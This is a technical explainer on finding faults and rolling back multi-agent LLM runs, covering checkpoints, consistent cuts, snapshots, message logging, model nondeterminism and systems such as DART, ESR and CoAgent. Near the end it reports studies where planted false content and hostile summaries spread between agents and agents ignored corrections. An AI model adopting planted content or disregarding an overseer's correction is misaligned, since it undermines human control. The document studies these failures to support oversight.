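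*S*(*j*) = (*p*ⱼ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

This total grows as *j* moves back toward the start. The researchers calculate it at the known error step of each past failure, then sort the results from smallest to largest. To catch the error 80% of the time with 99 past failures, they use the 80th value as the cutoff. In a new run, the range starts at the earliest step whose total does not exceed the cutoff and continues to the end. The overseer restores the state from just before the range starts.

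If the new run comes from the same kind of work as the past ones, the range contains the error at least 80% of the time, even if the model's scores are poor. Poor scores only make the range longer. On Who&When, the ranges left out only 12% of the run on average, so a rollback would have to repeat the other 88%. Another version left out about 31%, but only from the end of the run. Its range always begins at the first step, which may help a person reading the log but doesn't help choose a restore point.

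Feng and colleagues also tested rollback on school mathematics problems with planted errors. After going back to the start of the range, the agents solved 68% to 77% of the problems, depending on where the errors were. They solved nearly as many, 67% to 76%, after going back to the single most suspicious step.

### Inspecting a fork

Overseers can also look for the fault by opening a checkpoint and examining the saved state, which a log does not allow. In the hypothetical run, the column is present in A's files at minute 20 and missing at minute 40, so A must have removed it in between. With many checkpoints, an overseer can test the middle one first and then keep halving the remaining range, so searching a hundred checkpoints takes about seven tests. This works as long as the fault is easy to recognise and stays in place once it appears.

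If the files do not show the fault, the overseer can fork the run and study how the agent behaves. The original stays paused while a restored copy runs in isolation, with its own copy of the files and no working credentials for outside services. With working credentials, a copy of C might email the client again.

The overseer can question the copy without adding anything to the original's context. For example, it could ask a copy from minute 20 what it plans to do with each column. If the copy already intends to drop the wrong one, A had misunderstood the task before it touched the data. The checkpoint's files are then clean but its context isn't, so the overseer needs to go back further or correct the misunderstanding.

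The copy's answers are leads to check, because it writes them in response to a new question. If the overseer asks it at minute 40 why it dropped the column, it might say that most of the values were missing. The overseer can look at the data to see whether that is true, but even if so, that may not be why A dropped the column.

The overseer can also rerun the copy several times to estimate how often the mistake recurs. Suppose the overseer starts ten copies from minute 20 and stops each one when it has cleaned the data. If nine drop the column, something in the saved state or the instructions probably leads A to do so, and another attempt without changes is likely to fail. If only one does, the original mistake may have been chance, and trying again could work. Even if none does, the risk could still be considerable, because an agent that drops the column a quarter of the time would keep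 it in all ten reruns about 6% of the time.

The overseer can also compare copies from different checkpoints. If eight of ten copies from minute 20 produce a correct file, but none of ten from minute 40 does, the fault probably arose between those points. This tests for a decisive error more directly than reading a log does. Liao and colleagues note that methods based on repeated runs need a lot of computing. Starting from a checkpoint saves some of that computing because each copy repeats only the later part of the run.

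All of this depends on the copy behaving like the original, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, reruns often turned out differently. Isolation can also change what the agent does, for example when a service that worked before rejects its requests.

A copy from minute 20 also lacks the clarification that the orchestrator sent A at minute 25. If that clarification misled A, the copies may all keep the column, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that the original was just unlucky. Running some copies with the message and some without it would show whether it makes a difference.

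## Which saved states can be restored together

Once the overseer has chosen A's checkpoint from minute 20, B and C need checkpoints consistent with it. The three subagents never saved at the same moment, so every combination of their checkpoints combines states from different times. This causes a problem only when one agent's restored state includes a message that another agent, in its restored state, has not yet sent.

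Suppose the overseer restores B to minute 50 and leaves C as it is at minute 80. C still has a summary from B that arrived at minute 60, but B has no record of writing or sending it. A message that the receiver has a record of but the sender does not is an orphan message. B will probably write another summary, perhaps a different one, and C will then have two.

The opposite mismatch is less serious. The orchestrator sent A a clarification at minute 25, but A, restored to minute 20, has not received it. The two states are still consistent, because the clarification can be treated as a message in transit. The software only has to deliver it again, for which it needs its own copy. *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* explains that ordinary network software treats a message as delivered once the receiving computer acknowledges it, so it will not resend it after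 the receiver is rolled back.

### Consistent cuts

A set of saved states, one per agent, is a consistent cut if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. In the hypothetical run, A's checkpoint from minute 40, B's from minute 50 and C's from minute 45 form a consistent cut. B has not yet read A's file, and C has not yet received B's summary, so there are no orphan messages.

That cut also contains the fault, because A dropped the column at minute 35. Consistency only means that the states fit together. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives examples of consistent snapshots that hold a document that failed validation or a plan with outdated assumptions. The overseer needs a consistent cut without the fault. The recovery line is the most recent consistent cut to which the system can return after a given fault.

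Clock times are a poor guide to which states are free of the fault. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that needs no clock. One event happened before another in any of these cases:

- Both events are in the same process, and the first came earlier.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
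- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. A's mistake at minute 35 happened before C's email at minute 75, because the file and the summary connect them. C's checkpoint from minute 45 is later than the mistake by the clock, but no chain of messages leads from the mistake to the checkpoint, so the two are concurrent and the checkpoint is clean.

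Messages can also arrive out of order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a committing agent that may accept a code change only if the tests have passed and it knows of no later failure. A "passed" report that reaches this agent last may be older than a "failed" report it has already read. Sequence numbers on the reports would let the agent recover the true order.

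### What counts as a message between agents

The theory assumes that processes affect each other only through messages, so what the software treats as a message matters. Wu and colleagues' model of agent rollback, which draws on this theory, treats user inputs, tool results and communication between agents as messages. Their model also treats the workspace as a separate part of the run, so A's cleaned file is a message that A sends to the workspace at minute 38 and B receives from it at minute 55. If A returns to minute 20 and B still remembers the file, the file's contents are an orphan message.

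Software that tracks only direct messages will miss dependencies created through other channels. Lamport gave the example of a person who enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system can place the second request before the first because the call took place outside it. Agents can similarly affect each other through shared notes, databases, code repositories and web services.

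*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent removes an outdated option from a shared component, along with the attribute that stored its value. Three other agents then update the code that uses the component. One of them relies on the deleted attribute in code that runs only during debugging. The plan does not mention this dependency, every agent reports success, and the final tests fail. An overseer rolling back the first agent would likewise not see from the plan that the other agent's work depended on the deletion.

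Mraz and colleagues also measured the effect of such gaps on this task. Running the agents in parallel, in the planned order, took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but it produced errors. A corrected plan that included the missing dependencies succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential run.

One suggestion is to record everything an agent observes through its task inputs and tool calls. This includes searches, because the result of a search for every file that mentions a function would change if another file mentioned it. This record will overstate the dependencies. An agent that lists a folder of 500 files will appear to depend on all 500, so a rollback that removes one of them could cause the agent to be rolled back unnecessarily.

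### Taking a snapshot while the agents keep working

The simplest way to get a consistent cut is to stop all agents, wait until all messages have arrived, and save their states. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how to get one without stopping anything.

A version of their example shows what can go wrong. Suppose only one agent at a time may edit the final report, and agent B passes this right to agent C in a message. If the software saves B before B sends the message and C after C receives it, the restored run has two editors. If it saves B after B sends the message and C before C receives it, but doesn't save the message itself, the restored run has no editor.

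The algorithm assumes a fixed set of processes connected by one-way channels. A channel may be slow, but it delivers every message eventually, without errors and in the order sent. The processes share no clock and no memory. The steps, in terms of agents, are:

1. Any agent can start. It saves its state and then sends a marker, a special message with no effect on the task, along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
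2. When another agent receives its first marker, it saves its state before it handles any further message. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. After saving, each agent also records the messages that arrive on its other incoming channels, until a marker arrives on each of them. These are the messages in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel.

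Here is a short example with two agents.

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | B saves its state and sends C a marker |
| 1 | B sends message X to C |
| 2 | C sends message Y to B |
| 3 | The marker reaches C, which saves its state and sends B a marker |
| 4 | X reaches C |
| 5 | Y reaches B, which adds it to the snapshot |
| 6 | C's marker reaches B |

In the snapshot, B has not sent X, C has sent Y, and Y is in transit. The run was never in this state, because B had already sent X when C sent Y. But C had not yet received X, so X cannot have influenced Y. If C had sent Y before B sent X, the run would have looked the same to both agents and would have passed through the state in the snapshot.

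Chandy and Lamport prove that this always works. They label each event "before" or "after", depending on whether it happened before or after its own process saved its state. Suppose an "after" event comes immediately ahead of a "before" event. The two must belong to different processes. The second also cannot be the receipt of a message sent in the first, because a marker would have arrived ahead of that message, and the receiver would already have saved. So swapping the two events changes nothing for either process. Repeating such swaps puts all the "before" events first, and the state after the last of them is the snapshot. The system could therefore have reached the snapshot from the state in which recording began, and gone on from it to the state in which recording ended.

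Real agent systems do not meet all the assumptions. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) points out that the algorithm needs ordered channels, though later variants do not, and that each process must save its state atomically. For an agent, that means saving the context and the files together, with no changes during the save. Long model calls are less of a problem because an agent can finish the call before it handles the marker. The wait has the same effect as slow delivery, which the algorithm allows.

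Shared files are harder, because they are a form of shared memory. The workspace would have to take part in the algorithm as a process, saving its own state and passing on markers. If 1,000 subagents exchange messages only with an orchestrator, a snapshot takes a manageable 2,000 markers. If every agent could message every other, it would take about a million.

### Independent checkpoints and the domino effect

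The subagents in the hypothetical run use independent checkpointing, in which each process saves whenever it likes. This is easy to set up, and a process can choose a moment when it has little to save. The weakness appears when agents talk to each other often. Suppose B and C had also exchanged these four messages:

| Message | Minute sent | Minute received |
|---|---|---|
| B to C | 20 | 24 |
| C to B | 27 | 29 |
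| B to C | 40 | 44 |
| C to B | 48 | 49 |

The overseer restores C to minute 45, its last checkpoint before the bad summary arrived. This undoes the message C sent at minute 48. B received that message at minute 49, so B's checkpoint from minute 50 can't be used, and B has to return to minute 30. This undoes the message B sent at minute 40, which C had already received by minute 45, so C has to return to minute 25. That undoes the message C sent at minute 27, so B has to return to minute 0. This undoes the message B sent at minute 20, so C has to return to minute 0 too.

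This is the domino effect. Both agents start again, although each had three checkpoints and neither had touched the bad data before minute 55.

B's checkpoints from minutes 30 and 50 and C's from minutes 25 and 45 could not have helped, because they cannot belong to any consistent cut. Researchers call such checkpoints useless. Apart from the start of the run, the only saved states of B and C that fit together are B's from minute 70 and C's from minute 65, and by then both agents have the bad data. A checkpoint is useless when a zigzag of messages leads from it back to itself. For example, after saving at minute 45, C sends a message to B. B receives it in the same interval between saves in which it had earlier sent C a message, and that earlier message reached C before minute 45.

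Software can calculate the recovery line from records of the messages between processes. Each message carries its sender's name and the number of the sender's current interval between checkpoints, and the receiver stores both with its next checkpoint. After a failure, one process collects these records. Undoing an interval also undoes the same process's later intervals and every interval in which another process received a message sent during it. The collecting process follows these links until it finds no more intervals to undo, which leaves the last state that each process can keep.

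Elnozahy and colleagues also give a limit on how many checkpoints are worth keeping with this method. For *N* processes, the limit is *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which is 6 for three agents and about 500,000 for a thousand. But their survey covers only failures in which a process stops. The limit assumes that each process can return to its latest state unless another process forces it further back, so it doesn't hold when an overseer discovers a fault late.

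### Coordinated checkpoints

If B had saved at minute 45, as C did, their checkpoints would have formed a consistent pair, because B had already sent its message at minute 40 and C did not send its own until minute 48. Both agents could then have returned to minute 45 and kept 90 minutes of work between them.

Coordinated checkpointing ensures that the processes save states that can be restored together. In the simplest version, a coordinator signals every process to save. Each process stops, waits for the messages on its channels to arrive, makes a provisional checkpoint and reports back. Once all have reported, the coordinator signals them to make the checkpoints permanent and resume. If one fails to report, the previous set of checkpoints remains in use. The marker algorithm also produces a set that can be restored together, but without stopping the processes. Another version involves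 only the processes that have communicated with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint.

Elnozahy and colleagues conclude that coordination is the better choice overall. In the systems they reviewed, coordination messages added almost no overhead compared with writing the saved states to storage. Coordination also prevents the domino effect, and recovery is simple because every process returns to the same set of checkpoints. The main drawback is delay in systems that often send results to the outside world, since they have to complete a joint checkpoint before sending each one.

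Some agent frameworks already coordinate in this way. LangGraph does so at the end of each round of steps. This makes fast agents wait for slow ones. If A is running a ten-minute script, B and C may sit idle until it ends. LangGraph's checkpoints also leave out the workspace, so agents that exchange files can still end up with orphan messages.

A system designed for crashes can delete each joint checkpoint when the next one is complete, but an overseer still needs the older ones.

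### Checkpoints triggered by messages

A third method, communication-induced checkpointing, lets agents save when they like but sometimes forces an extra save when a message arrives. In its simplest form, every agent keeps a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each scheduled checkpoint. Each message carries the sender's counter. If an agent receives a message with a higher number than its own, it must save before reading the message, and it then adopts the higher number. Checkpoints with the same number always form a consistent cut.

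With this rule, B and C would have avoided the domino effect. C's scheduled checkpoint at minute 25 raises its counter to 1, so its next message forces B to save at minute 29. B's scheduled checkpoint at minute 30 raises its counter to 2, so its next message forces C to save at minute 44. In the same way, B has to save at minute 49, and C has to save at minute 60, just before it reads the bad summary. C's last forced checkpoint has the same number as B's checkpoint from minute 50, so the overseer can restore the two together. C then loses no good work, and B loses five minutes of it.

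The drawback is four forced checkpoints on top of six scheduled ones. Three of the four come just a minute before a scheduled checkpoint, making the scheduled one nearly pointless.

Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues (1999), in *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, found the same pattern in practice when they ran four scientific programs on four workstations with three versions of the method. Processes made at least twice as many forced checkpoints as scheduled ones. In the worst case, each process made 63 forced checkpoints and 6 scheduled ones under a version designed to break up any suspected zigzag immediately. The simple counter rule lengthened running times by about 11% to 42%. In simulations with 4, 8 and 16 processes, the number of forced checkpoints per process grew almost in proportion to the number of processes.

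Skipping a scheduled checkpoint if a forced one had just happened gave better results. For one program, a 90-second version of this rule cut forced checkpoints under the counter rule from 15 to 7 per process, and scheduled ones from 6 to 3.

Each process in these programs exchanged between 7 and 64 messages per second, far more than most agents do. Alvisi and colleagues found that the method works best when messages are few and irregular, so it may suit agents better than it suited scientific programs. But if an orchestrator saves and then messages a thousand subagents, that one save can force a thousand others.

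### Message logging

Message logging can return an agent to moments between its checkpoints, while these other methods can only return it to the checkpoints themselves. The software records each unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, along with the event's content and position in the order. To recover a state later than a checkpoint, it restores that checkpoint and replays the events that followed to the agent in their original order.

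This relies on the piecewise-deterministic assumption that, between two recorded events, a process starting from the same state always does the same thing. If the assumption holds, the replay exactly rebuilds the earlier states and every message the process sent. The software only has to stop those messages from going out a second time.

A log would have prevented the domino effect too. The overseer could have restored C to minute 45 and replayed its log up to minute 60, just before the summary. C's state would then have included sending the message at minute 48, so B's copy would not have been an orphan and B would not have had to return to minute 30.

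The main varieties differ in when the log reaches storage that survives a crash:

- Pessimistic logging stores each event before it can affect anything else. Only the crashed process has to go back, but every process keeps waiting for storage.
- Optimistic logging stores events in batches a little later. It is faster, but a crash can destroy the newest entries. If B reads a file, sends C a summary and crashes before the log is stored, nobody can reproduce the summary for certain, and C has to go back too.
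- Causal logging attaches the entries that are not yet stored to outgoing messages. B's summary would carry the record of what B had read, so C could supply it after the crash. This is fast and creates no orphans, but recovery is complicated.

In their survey, Elnozahy and colleagues note that every commercial system they knew of used pessimistic logging because it makes recovery simple. Pessimistic logging looks even better for agents, since a model call usually takes seconds and storing its result takes a tiny fraction of that time. The survey also found that logging worked better with coordinated checkpoints than with independent ones.

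### Replaying a language model

Software that treats a language model call as ordinary computation can't rely on rerunning the call to get the same result, because the same context can produce different text. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that crashes after considering several possible edits but before writing any of them, so its reasoning is lost.

The remedy is to log each model output and tool result as an unpredictable event. The replay then copies the recorded outputs into the context instead of calling the model, which restores the agent's history word for word. Such logs are small, since 100,000 tokens of English text take up roughly 400 kilobytes.

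Tool calls need more care. Elnozahy and colleagues separate requests that a replay should answer from the log, such as asking for the time, from requests that it has to carry out again because they change the process's surroundings. An agent's web search belongs with the former. A command that starts a database server has to run again, unless the checkpoint already contains the running server. (Payments and emails need rules of their own.)

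Once the replay reaches the end of the log, the model writes new text, which may differ from what it wrote the first time. So the overseer cannot leave an orphan message in place and count on the restored agent to send the same message again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent made a bank transfer and then went back to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all ten trials, the bank treated the repeated transfer as a new payment because the agent had given it a new reference number. Such numbers are meant to be random, so a difference was easy to produce here, but other differences arise even when nobody wants randomness.

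The obvious source of variation is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that this draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so the same starting value gives the same draws if everything else is equal. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, so the software always picks the most likely token.

The output can still change, because computers round numbers and a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds up millions of numbers for each token, and the order depends on how many requests the server handles together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company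 Thinking Machines Lab, which found that changing server load is the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers. In many large models, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that which parts it uses can also depend on other users' requests.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much one changed token alters the rest of an answer. They gave a small Llama model 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server and compared the answers, each 512 tokens long. Usually the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. An agent that works for days writes thousands of passages of that length, so a long run is very unlikely to repeat exactly.

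Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing versions of the basic calculations that always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the server is handling. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a model with these changes gave identical output in 1,000 runs. The overhead was about 62%, which the developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced to about 34%.

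Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown in some conditions. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, SGLang slowed all eleven, and total speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text normally, then checks it in short stretches using a fixed order of addition. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check.

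Few overseers can use these fixes, which work only if the model, software and type of hardware stay the same. Customers of a commercial model service control none of these. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described batch-dependent output at temperature zero as a problem in both live services and offline tests. Even a repeatable model would give a different answer if a web page it read had changed since the first attempt.

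## Rolling back one subagent while the others keep their work

A subagent can roll back alone if no agent that keeps its current state has used anything the subagent produced after the restore point. In the hypothetical run, A fails this test because B read A's cleaned file at minute 55.

The test is the rule for a consistent cut, with files and shared notes counted as messages. Let *r*ᵢ be the moment to which agent *i* returns, or the present if the agent is not rolled back. The restore points pass the test if no agent *j* used, before *r*ⱼ, anything that another agent *i* produced after *r*ᵢ. If A's restore point comes before the fault, restore points that pass the test also clear the fault from the other agents. The fault could only have reached them through something A produced after its restore point, and every agent that used that output has returned to a moment before it did so.

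Subagents usually report to the orchestrator when they finish something, which makes the test harder to pass. If A had reported at minute 38 that the data was clean, the orchestrator would have used A's output. Under a strict reading of the test, the orchestrator would have to be rolled back too, along with every subagent it had instructed since. The overseer would probably prefer to tell the orchestrator that the report no longer holds, but that only helps if agents act on corrections.

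### Tracing who used what

An overseer, or software working for one, can find the agents that have to go back as follows:

1. Set the faulty agent's restore point to its last checkpoint before the fault, and leave the other agents at the present.
2. List everything that agent produced after its restore point, including messages, files, database entries and notes in shared memory.
3. Find every agent that used something on the list, and when it first did so.
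4. Move each of these agents back to its last checkpoint before that time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the agents that have just moved, until no more agents have to move.
6. Deliver again any messages that the restored agents have lost but whose senders still remember sending them.

Agents only move backward and each has a limited number of checkpoints, so the procedure always ends. It moves an agent back only when necessary, so it keeps as much work as the checkpoints allow.

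Step 3 requires a record of what each agent read. CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' concurrency-control system, gets this record by requiring the developer of every tool to declare which objects a call reads and which it changes. The developer has to do this because the software can't reliably infer those effects from the call.

This approach needs structured tools because shell commands don't declare what they read or change. On a test system that offered only a shell, CoAgent used a helper agent to build 25 such tools as they were needed. The agents completed 63 of 71 tasks with these tools, compared with 45 using the shell alone. They also took 20% less time, so keeping better records doesn't have to slow agents down.

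Some dependencies come through shared tools or settings and don't look like reads. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that registers a data-formatting tool with a preference for one date format. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expects a different format, and misreads the dates. An ordinary log shows only a successful tool call. The list in step 2 should therefore include any tools and settings that the faulty agent registered or changed.

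Tracing can also lead the overseer to roll back agents that were never affected. Lyu and colleagues point out that most changes to what agents have read don't matter to their plans, so the overseer can take an agent off the rollback list after checking how it used the material.

### The rollback in the hypothetical run

A returns to minute 20. After that point it produced the cleaned file, which B read at minute 55, so B returns to its checkpoint from minute 50. After minute 50, B produced the summary that reached C at minute 60, so C returns to minute 45. After minute 45, C produced only the email to the client, which no other agent used, and the procedure ends. (The email itself is still in the client's inbox.)

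| Choice | A loses | B loses | C loses | Total agent-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| All three return to minute 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| A to 20, B to 50, C to 45 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 125 |
| A alone, if B had not read the file | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Returning all three to minute 20 would require a joint checkpoint from that moment, which this run doesn't have.

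Of the 125 lost minutes, 35 were good work that the agents lose only because their checkpoints were some time before the trouble. With a message log, the software could bring B forward to minute 55 and C to minute 60, cutting the loss to 105 minutes.

The delay to the project is separate from the amount of work lost. If every step takes as long as before, A writes the file again after 18 minutes, when B is already waiting for it. The summary takes 5 minutes to reach C, and C needs another 15 to write to the client. A corrected email can go out 38 minutes after the rollback, compared with 55 minutes if all three return to minute 20 and 75 after a full restart.

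The software also has to resend A the clarification from minute 25. If that clarification answered a question A asked at minute 22, the restored A would receive an answer to a question it has not asked. That question would also count in the test, because the orchestrator would have used something A produced after minute 20. An overseer could reasonably accept this if the answer makes sense by itself.

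If the subagents share a workspace, restoring all of it to minute 20 would erase B's and C's files too. The software should restore only the files that each agent changed after its own restore point. If two agents edited the same file in turn, the second built on the first one's version and so used its output.

### DART, a system that checks before it rolls back

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies a similar test automatically. In its example, a scheduling assistant has one subtask that looks up three people's calendars and proposes times, and a second that picks a time and sends invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the calendar data turns out to be out of date. The software could easily restore and repeat the calendar subtask, but the new list of times might not include the one in the invitations.

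DART works with agents that follow an explicit workflow, in which developers have defined the possible steps in advance. When a subtask fails, DART first identifies which one it was. It accepts a point in that subtask as a recoverable boundary only if the point meets four conditions:

- **Decidable:** The software can tell exactly which occurrence of the subtask the point belongs to. An agent planning a route may run the same subtask once for each stop.
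- **Closed:** The subtask has something complete to hand over. If the agent is still waiting for the user to choose a place, the stop is not ready, even if the workflow would allow the agent to move on.
- **Separable:** Repeating the work from that point would not reopen other subtasks.
- **Controllable:** The rules on side effects allow the software to go back past that point.

DART saves checkpoints at these boundaries and at the start of each subtask. A subtask is committed once it meets a completion condition that the developers wrote beforehand. If a committed subtask has already used the failed subtask's output, DART refuses the rollback. Otherwise it restores the latest checkpoint that satisfies all the rules, or reruns the whole task if there is none.

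Yang and colleagues switched this check off in a scheduling task to show that it matters. Two committed subtasks had used the output of an earlier one, and one of the two had finalised the schedule. DART refused to restore the earlier subtask when the check was on, but when it was off, the restore went ahead and discarded both dependent subtasks. A restore built on LangGraph invalidated the same two subtasks.

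DART and a full rerun both completed every task in another comparison, which covered failures where earlier commitments limited how far the agent could go back.

| Type of task | Actions repeated, full rerun | Actions repeated, DART | Recovery time, full rerun | Recovery time, DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | 1 | 25.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Scheduling | 29 | 1 | 34.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | 2 | 21.2 s | 2.1 s |

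Going back to the start of the failed subtask never worked on these failures. On more ordinary failures, it worked as well as DART and repeated the same number of actions.

Across five types of task, DART made 47 decisions about whether to allow a local rollback. It allowed 35, none of them unsafe, and blocked 12, all with good reason. It blocked seven because of a side effect and five because another subtask had used the output. These results are good, but the sample is small. Even if 8% of the rollbacks DART allows were unsafe, it would have about a 5% chance of allowing 35 without an unsafe one. The audit also relied on specifications the researchers prepared themselves, with no independent reviewers.

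DART saves work by finding a late restore point inside the failed subtask. In one scheduling case, the last display step failed after the agent had submitted a form. DART resumed just after the submission and repeated one action, while a full rerun repeated 26. The hypothetical run has no such point, because A made its mistake before it wrote the file that B used. If B's subtask counted as committed, DART would not roll A back and would instead rerun everything, which would take 240 agent-minutes. It doesn't search for the intermediate solution, which would take 125.

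DART probably wouldn't react to A's mistake, because it responds to visible failures such as tool errors, timeouts and missing inputs. Silent faults are explicitly out of scope. DART also needs people to review the boundaries, hand-overs and rules on side effects in advance, which suits a booking system that runs the same workflow every day better than an orchestrator that creates subtasks as it goes.

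Falling back to a full rerun of the scheduling task would send a second set of invitations unless something prevents it, even though Yang and colleagues describe full reruns as always safe.

### When other agents have already used the output

Cascading the rollback, as in the hypothetical run, is the safest response because it removes the false information from every context it reached. However, it discards a lot of work when many agents have read the same thing. If 200 subagents had read A's file 25 minutes earlier, sending them all back would discard at least 5,000 agent-minutes of work, or about 83 hours.

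The overseer could instead remove the false information from the receivers' contexts and leave the rest. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a method for this called Epistemic State Replication (ESR). Each agent has a permanent log of evidence and a separate set of beliefs. The software stores each belief with the evidence and earlier beliefs that support it, and builds the agent's prompt from these records. When the software deactivates a belief, it leaves that belief out of new prompts.

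In their example, a brief network fault leads an agent to believe that a database called Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and notes that all traffic should go to Database-1. If an operator restores only the database, the agent still believes the database has crashed and shuts it down again. ESR therefore deactivates the false belief and everything derived from it, directly or through other beliefs. If a derived belief also has other support, a model tries to derive it again from that support, and the software keeps it if a check confirms it.

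In the hypothetical run, the false belief would be that A's file contains all the client's data. B would lose the results it calculated from the file but keep what it had learned about the client's questions, and would not have to return to minute 50.

He and Yu tested the method in a simulation where five agents managed 100 cloud services. When they restored only the services after a false alarm, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per failure. When they also corrected the agents' beliefs, the average fell to 0.15. They call the result illustrative because it comes from a single recorded simulation. Restoring only the services also left the agents' contexts unchanged, so the comparison supports correcting the contexts somehow, but restoring them from an older checkpoint might have worked just as well.

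ESR also depends on complete records of what supports each belief. If B used the file but the software didn't record it, the correction would leave B's conclusions unchanged.

Most agents today have no such records. Their context is a transcript, and the easy way to correct it is to add a message saying that A's file was wrong. Some evidence suggests that this often fails. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they had recalled it. They also cite a test of whether memory systems update the facts that depend on a changed fact. Current systems scored 3%.

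CoAgent's results are more encouraging. CoAgent tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether the change affects its plan. Lyu and colleagues found that even agents using a cheap model misjudged this in only 5% of trials. The notices name the object that changed and arrive before the agent's next decision, which probably makes them easier to act on than a general correction given much earlier. An overseer who writes to B should likewise name the file, the missing column and the results that relied on it.

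Errors are also harder to correct once an agent has summarised its history. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had one agent write hostile messages in a discussion, then gave the other agents a summary of it. The summaries passed a standard filter for toxic language, but agents that read them still became more hostile than agents in matching neutral discussions. Cleaning the messages before summarising them greatly reduced the effect, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment measured tone in older models, and false figures may carry over differently. Still, if C has compacted its context since minute 60, a conclusion based on B's wrong figures may survive in a phrase such as "the analysis found no regional difference", which a search for the figures would miss.

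The overseer can also keep B's work and recheck it. Suppose B wrote a program that reads A's file and calculates averages. Once A has produced a correct file, B can run the program again in seconds, and if the averages it reported don't change, the summary to C is still correct. This works when the bad output affected only the numbers. If B chose its method because the column was missing, the fault also shaped the program. The overseer would have to read B's reasoning to find out whether that happened, and returning B to minute 50 may be less work.

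Sometimes very little needs to change. Lyu and colleagues note that in the case where one agent copied a service before another had repaired it, only the version in the copy was wrong. The copying agent could fix this with a single command and keep the rest of its work.

### How far errors spread

The choice between these responses depends partly on how reliably an error passes from one agent to the next. Wang's *Persistent Semantic Entities* measures this directly in a chain of four agents with planted false content. The share of outputs that reflected that content rose from 40% at the first stage to 75% at the fourth, so an overseer can't assume that later agents will filter out an earlier one's mistake.

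Whether planted content lasted also depended on its type. A planted preference was still in force ten turns later in every model tested for this, and so was a planted instruction if the model had adopted it. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini corrected false facts, while two Qwen coding models kept them. A bad instruction from an orchestrator may therefore last longer than a wrong fact that a subagent can check.

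Wang planted this content deliberately, and some of the models are now old. Ordinary mistakes could spread less, because nobody designs them to be adopted, or more easily if they look plausible. A model can use its training to reject a false claim about the capital of France, but C can't use its training to work out how many columns the client's data should have.

### Designs that limit the spread

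If each agent has its own copy of the files, no other agent can use its work until it hands that copy over. Before then, as far as files are concerned, it can be rolled back alone. Separate copies may also improve the work. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from DART's, reports figures for CAID, a system that gives agents separate workspaces and checks the results when it merges them. CAID succeeded on 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for a team sharing one workspace.

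With separate workspaces, the difficulty comes at the merge. An ordinary merge finds no conflict when agents edit different files, so it would miss a clash like the earlier one, in which one agent deleted an attribute that another agent's code still used. Tests run after the merge can catch such a clash but could miss a subtler mismatch. Lyu and colleagues add that a reviewer has to guess each agent's intentions from the finished code, and that nobody can copy a live server cluster for every agent. In the hypothetical run, B also needs A's file long before the end, and separate workspaces cannot help after A hands it over.

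Concurrency control lets agents share files and services while software manages their conflicts. CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. When an agent reads something, it sees only its own changes and those of agents ranked before it. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies the later-ranked agent, which repairs the affected steps. If two changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the software can use an undo procedure that each tool prepared in advance.

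The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each is notified of the other's changes, both keep halving forever. With the fixed order, only the later agent is notified, so it adjusts its number once and stops.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten workloads in which the agents' tasks conflicted. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time, was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locking, where an agent reserves whatever it reads or changes until it finishes, was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and got stuck an average of 0.81 times per trial. With no coordination, the agents passed 13% of trials.

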